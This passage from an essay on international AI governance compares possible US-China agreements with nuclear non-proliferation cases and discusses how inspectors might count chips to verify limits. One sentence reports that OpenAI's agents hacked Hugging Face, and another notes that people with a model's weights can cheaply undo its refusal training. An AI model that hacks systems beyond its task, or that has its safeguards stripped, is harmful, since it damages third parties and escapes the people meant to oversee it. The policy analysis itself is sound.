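The agreement between Argentina and Brazil has lasted since 1991 even though it does not authorize force. But neither country was giving up a chance to dominate the world, so the agreement's success does not show that a similar treaty would restrain two superpowers.

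South Africa's experience suggests another difficulty with threats. After foreign pressure closed its test site in 1977, it built its bombs indoors, where satellites could not see them. Governments that feared sabotage might likewise scatter or hide their data centres, making it harder for rivals to tell what they were doing.

Hendrycks and colleagues recognize that a rival could mistake an ordinary data centre for a dangerous project, and they want states to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. Their alternative to a treaty would therefore also need some of the verification they say a treaty lacks.

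### The United States and China as partners in a bargain

Argentina and Brazil had fairly equal nuclear programs when they agreed to inspections. But China is still behind the United States in chips, by "probably many years" according to Bessent, who had a reason to stress the American lead. An agreement to stop at present levels would preserve that lead, so China may see the agreement as a way to keep it in second place.

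Some evidence suggests that China already sees American proposals this way. Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that Chinese officials naturally view any American proposal for limits "as being a trap". The Soviet Union similarly saw the Baruch Plan of 1946 as an attempt to preserve American nuclear dominance. Benjamin Boudreaux and his colleagues, whose 2025 study Hatz reviews, argue that the NPT became possible only after both superpowers were vulnerable to each other's weapons.

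An agreement between the United States and China could cover most of the leading AI developers, because all six companies that had reached GPT-5's score by May 2026 are American or Chinese. But Argentina and Brazil signed even a loose nuclear agreement only after they had settled their dispute over the Itaipu dam, and the United States and China are still at odds over Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips.

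The two governments have been talking about AI since 2023, when Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California. According to the Los Angeles Times, the Chinese delegation at talks in Switzerland the next year treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. In November 2024 the two countries nevertheless agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The new Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until the spring of 2026, when the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in both capitals.

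In September 2026 Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The passages that ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes from the two governments' statements don't limit what companies may develop. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

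The same article reports that Bessent expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. A week later, on 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had yet said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that no major operation should begin without them. This would limit how armed forces use AI, but not how companies develop it. No written statement after the talks included the understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) adds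 that neither side has explained how it will work. China's state news agency reported only a more general remark by Xi, that the two countries should ensure AI "remains under human control" (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). It is unclear whether the dialogue held the session promised for November.

An incident channel would be useful even without limits on development, as the early warnings between Argentina and Brazil were. Those governments reported their own projects, but the United States and China would often have to report accidents at private companies. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that each country would first need rules requiring its companies to report serious incidents to the government. The two sides would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before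 one warns the other.

Triolo thought an AI agent breaking into websites in either country would be a likely reason for an alert. OpenAI's agents did something similar when they hacked Hugging Face in July. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the channel to cover incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the September results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

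Argentina and Brazil took 12 years to get from their first nuclear agreement to their first mutual inspections. American and Chinese specialists could begin in much the same way, by meeting regularly and comparing how they test models. But the leading models could change greatly in 12 years, so an agreement that developed that slowly might come too late to stop the models that worry officials now.

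### What inspectors could count

Nuclear inspectors could weigh uranium and plutonium. For AI, many of the studies in Hatz's review propose counting advanced chips, because chips are physical objects that only a few companies can make. Mauricio Baker, who studied how states verified nuclear arms agreements, argued in 2023 that verifying AI agreements could be manageable too if governments focused on chips and prepared the methods and institutions early.

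| What an agreement might cover | Possible evidence | What inspectors could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Sales and shipping records, inventories, location checks | Smuggled chips and chips sold before the records began |
| Data-centre power | Electricity records, satellite images | Small sites, and what the chips are computing |
| Large training runs | Operators' logs, visits to data centres | Training that operators disguise as other work |
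| Trained models | Declared copies of the weights | Undeclared copies |
| Algorithms and researchers' knowledge | Publications, interviews | Most of it |

Inspectors could use a chip count much as they used the uranium balance in South Africa:

M = D + S + R + U

M is the number of chips that manufacturers have supplied to a country, D the number in declared data centres, and S the number in storage or transit. R is the number that owners have verifiably scrapped or exported, and U is the number that nobody can account for. A large U could mean careless records or a hidden data centre.

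A rough calculation shows how accurate the count would have to be. Suppose one chip can perform 10^15 calculations per second and achieves 40% of that in practice. The number of chips needed to complete 10^25 calculations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, within 90 days would be:

N = 10^25 ÷ (0.4 × 10^15 × 90 × 86,400) ≈ 3,200

If the country had a million such chips, a counting error of 1% would leave 10,000 unaccounted for, enough for three secret training runs of this size at once. Inspectors had the same difficulty with South Africa's depleted uranium.

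Larger runs would be much harder to hide. A run with 100 times as many calculations would need about 320,000 chips, nearly a third of the country's total. If each chip and its cooling used 1.5 kilowatts, the site would draw about 480 megawatts, roughly half the capacity of Colossus 2, compared with about 5 megawatts for the smaller run. A chip count could therefore support a limit on the largest training runs, but it would become less useful as better methods let companies build equally capable models with less computation.

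Inspectors who visited every few months could also miss the smaller run, because a company with 32,000 chips could finish it in nine days. The IAEA relies on cameras and seals between visits, but AI inspectors would probably need equipment that continuously recorded how operators used their chips.

Monitoring data centres would be harder than monitoring South Africa's Y Plant, which only enriched uranium. A data centre may train a new model one week and answer customers' questions the next, and may use about the same amount of electricity for both. Inspectors would need to see what the chips were doing without learning the company's secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could examine a company's code on site and report only whether the company had followed the rules, though they call the idea speculative. Patell and Guest say the technology for checking what AI systems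 can do is still in its early stages, and cite an estimate that chips able to enforce limits themselves could take several years to develop.

ABACC can have engineers from each country's nuclear industry inspect the other's facilities partly because Argentina and Brazil enriched uranium in different ways. American and Chinese AI companies use similar methods, so an inspector from a competitor could learn a great deal. An international agency might reassure both sides, but it would need to hire people with the same expertise and keep them from passing on what they learned.

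### Whether a declaration is complete

Following a 2025 verification study by Baker and colleagues, Patell and Guest separate the question of whether the AI systems a rival knows about obey the rules from the question of whether powerful systems exist that it does not know about. The second is the completeness question that the IAEA faced in South Africa. To rule out secret data centres, inspectors might have to track most of a country's computing power. Another 2025 study, by Ben Harack and colleagues, also stresses how hard it is to verify that something does not exist.

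The IAEA could not fully rule out a second enrichment plant in South Africa. AI inspectors would have less physical evidence to go on, because chips are not radioactive and leave no telltale particles. They could still look for large power connections, unusual equipment purchases and employees willing to report a hidden site.

Old records would help inspectors, as they did at the Y Plant. If governments required AI companies to keep their current records of chip purchases, electricity use and training runs, later inspectors would have evidence that wasn't prepared for them.

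The largest uncertainty would probably concern trained models. The uranium balance works because removing uranium from a plant leaves a gap that careful measurement may reveal. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so even a perfect inventory would not show how many copies exist. A copy can also change after inspection. Patell and Guest note that people with access to a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests.

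Knowledge matters more in AI than in nuclear weapons. South Africa's bomb designers kept their expertise but couldn't use it without highly enriched uranium, whereas an AI researcher who remembers an improved training method can use it wherever there are enough chips. Governments could not verify that researchers had forgotten a method or that companies had deleted every copy of it. Inspection could therefore support a ban on very large training runs, but it could hardly support a ban on particular methods.

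### Is the nuclear comparison misleading?

Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, object to comparing AI with nuclear technology. Michael Horowitz is a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, and Lauren Kahn is an analyst at Georgetown University. They argue that AI has many more uses than nuclear technology and has no scarce ingredient like plutonium or enriched uranium. They also argue that AI's strategic value grows gradually, whereas a country either has nuclear weapons or does not, and even an old bomb changes its position in the world.

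Their point about uses applies to the four countries, which gave up their weapons programs but kept their civil nuclear work. A government that halted frontier AI would also give up improvements in products that people already use.

AI has no scarce ingredient, which weakens the case for inspections, but this matters less for explaining why the four governments stopped. Horowitz and Kahn describe the nuclear control system as essentially an export cartel. South Africa, Argentina and Brazil all learned to enrich uranium despite that cartel, then accepted limits for political reasons. Even if Horowitz and Kahn are right that nobody can deny AI to a determined country, that country might still choose to stop.

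The contrast between the gradual value of AI and the all-or-nothing value of nuclear weapons is weaker in these cases than in nuclear history generally. Argentina wanted an enrichment plant partly to strengthen its position in negotiations, and Sweden kept the option of a bomb open for a decade without building one. Both got some value from an unfinished program, as a country can from AI. But South Africa had a clear end point, when it had no bombs left. A government that halted AI would have to choose a level of ability at which to stop, and its rivals might want a different one.

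Hatz's review records several more objections, which differ in how much they matter here.

| Difference between AI and nuclear technology | Does it matter for the four cases? |
|---|---|
| Private companies lead AI development | Yes, because the four governments controlled or owned most of the work they stopped |
| AI changes quickly | Yes, because Sweden waited a decade and ABACC took years to set up |
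| Software is hard to monitor | Yes for inspections, but much less for Sweden, which stopped mainly for domestic reasons |
| Governments disagree about the danger of AI, and nothing like Hiroshima has united them | Less, because the four governments acted without waiting for worldwide agreement |
| The IAEA has struggled to enforce its rules | Little, because these governments had mostly decided to cooperate |

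Hatz accepts that AI and nuclear technology differ a great deal, but argues that the differences can make a comparison useful, because we can learn from finding out why a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. The comparison also offers ideas such as deterrence, and is a reminder to officials that governments once seriously discussed proposals as radical as international ownership of nuclear materials.

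We can't learn from her review how often the comparison leads to good policy, because she included only studies that used nuclear history to make recommendations for AI, and most of those researchers already thought that history had something to teach. But her argument holds for the uranium balance. Knowing that the balance depends on atoms, which nobody can copy, lets us see why counting chips might work and counting copies of a model would not.

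Horowitz and Kahn would rather build on bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets safety standards for air travel. Similar standards could make AI safer to use, and governments could adopt them without settling who is ahead. But aviation regulators oversee an industry that everyone expects to continue, so their experience is of little use for understanding how a country might decide to give up a technology it could have developed.
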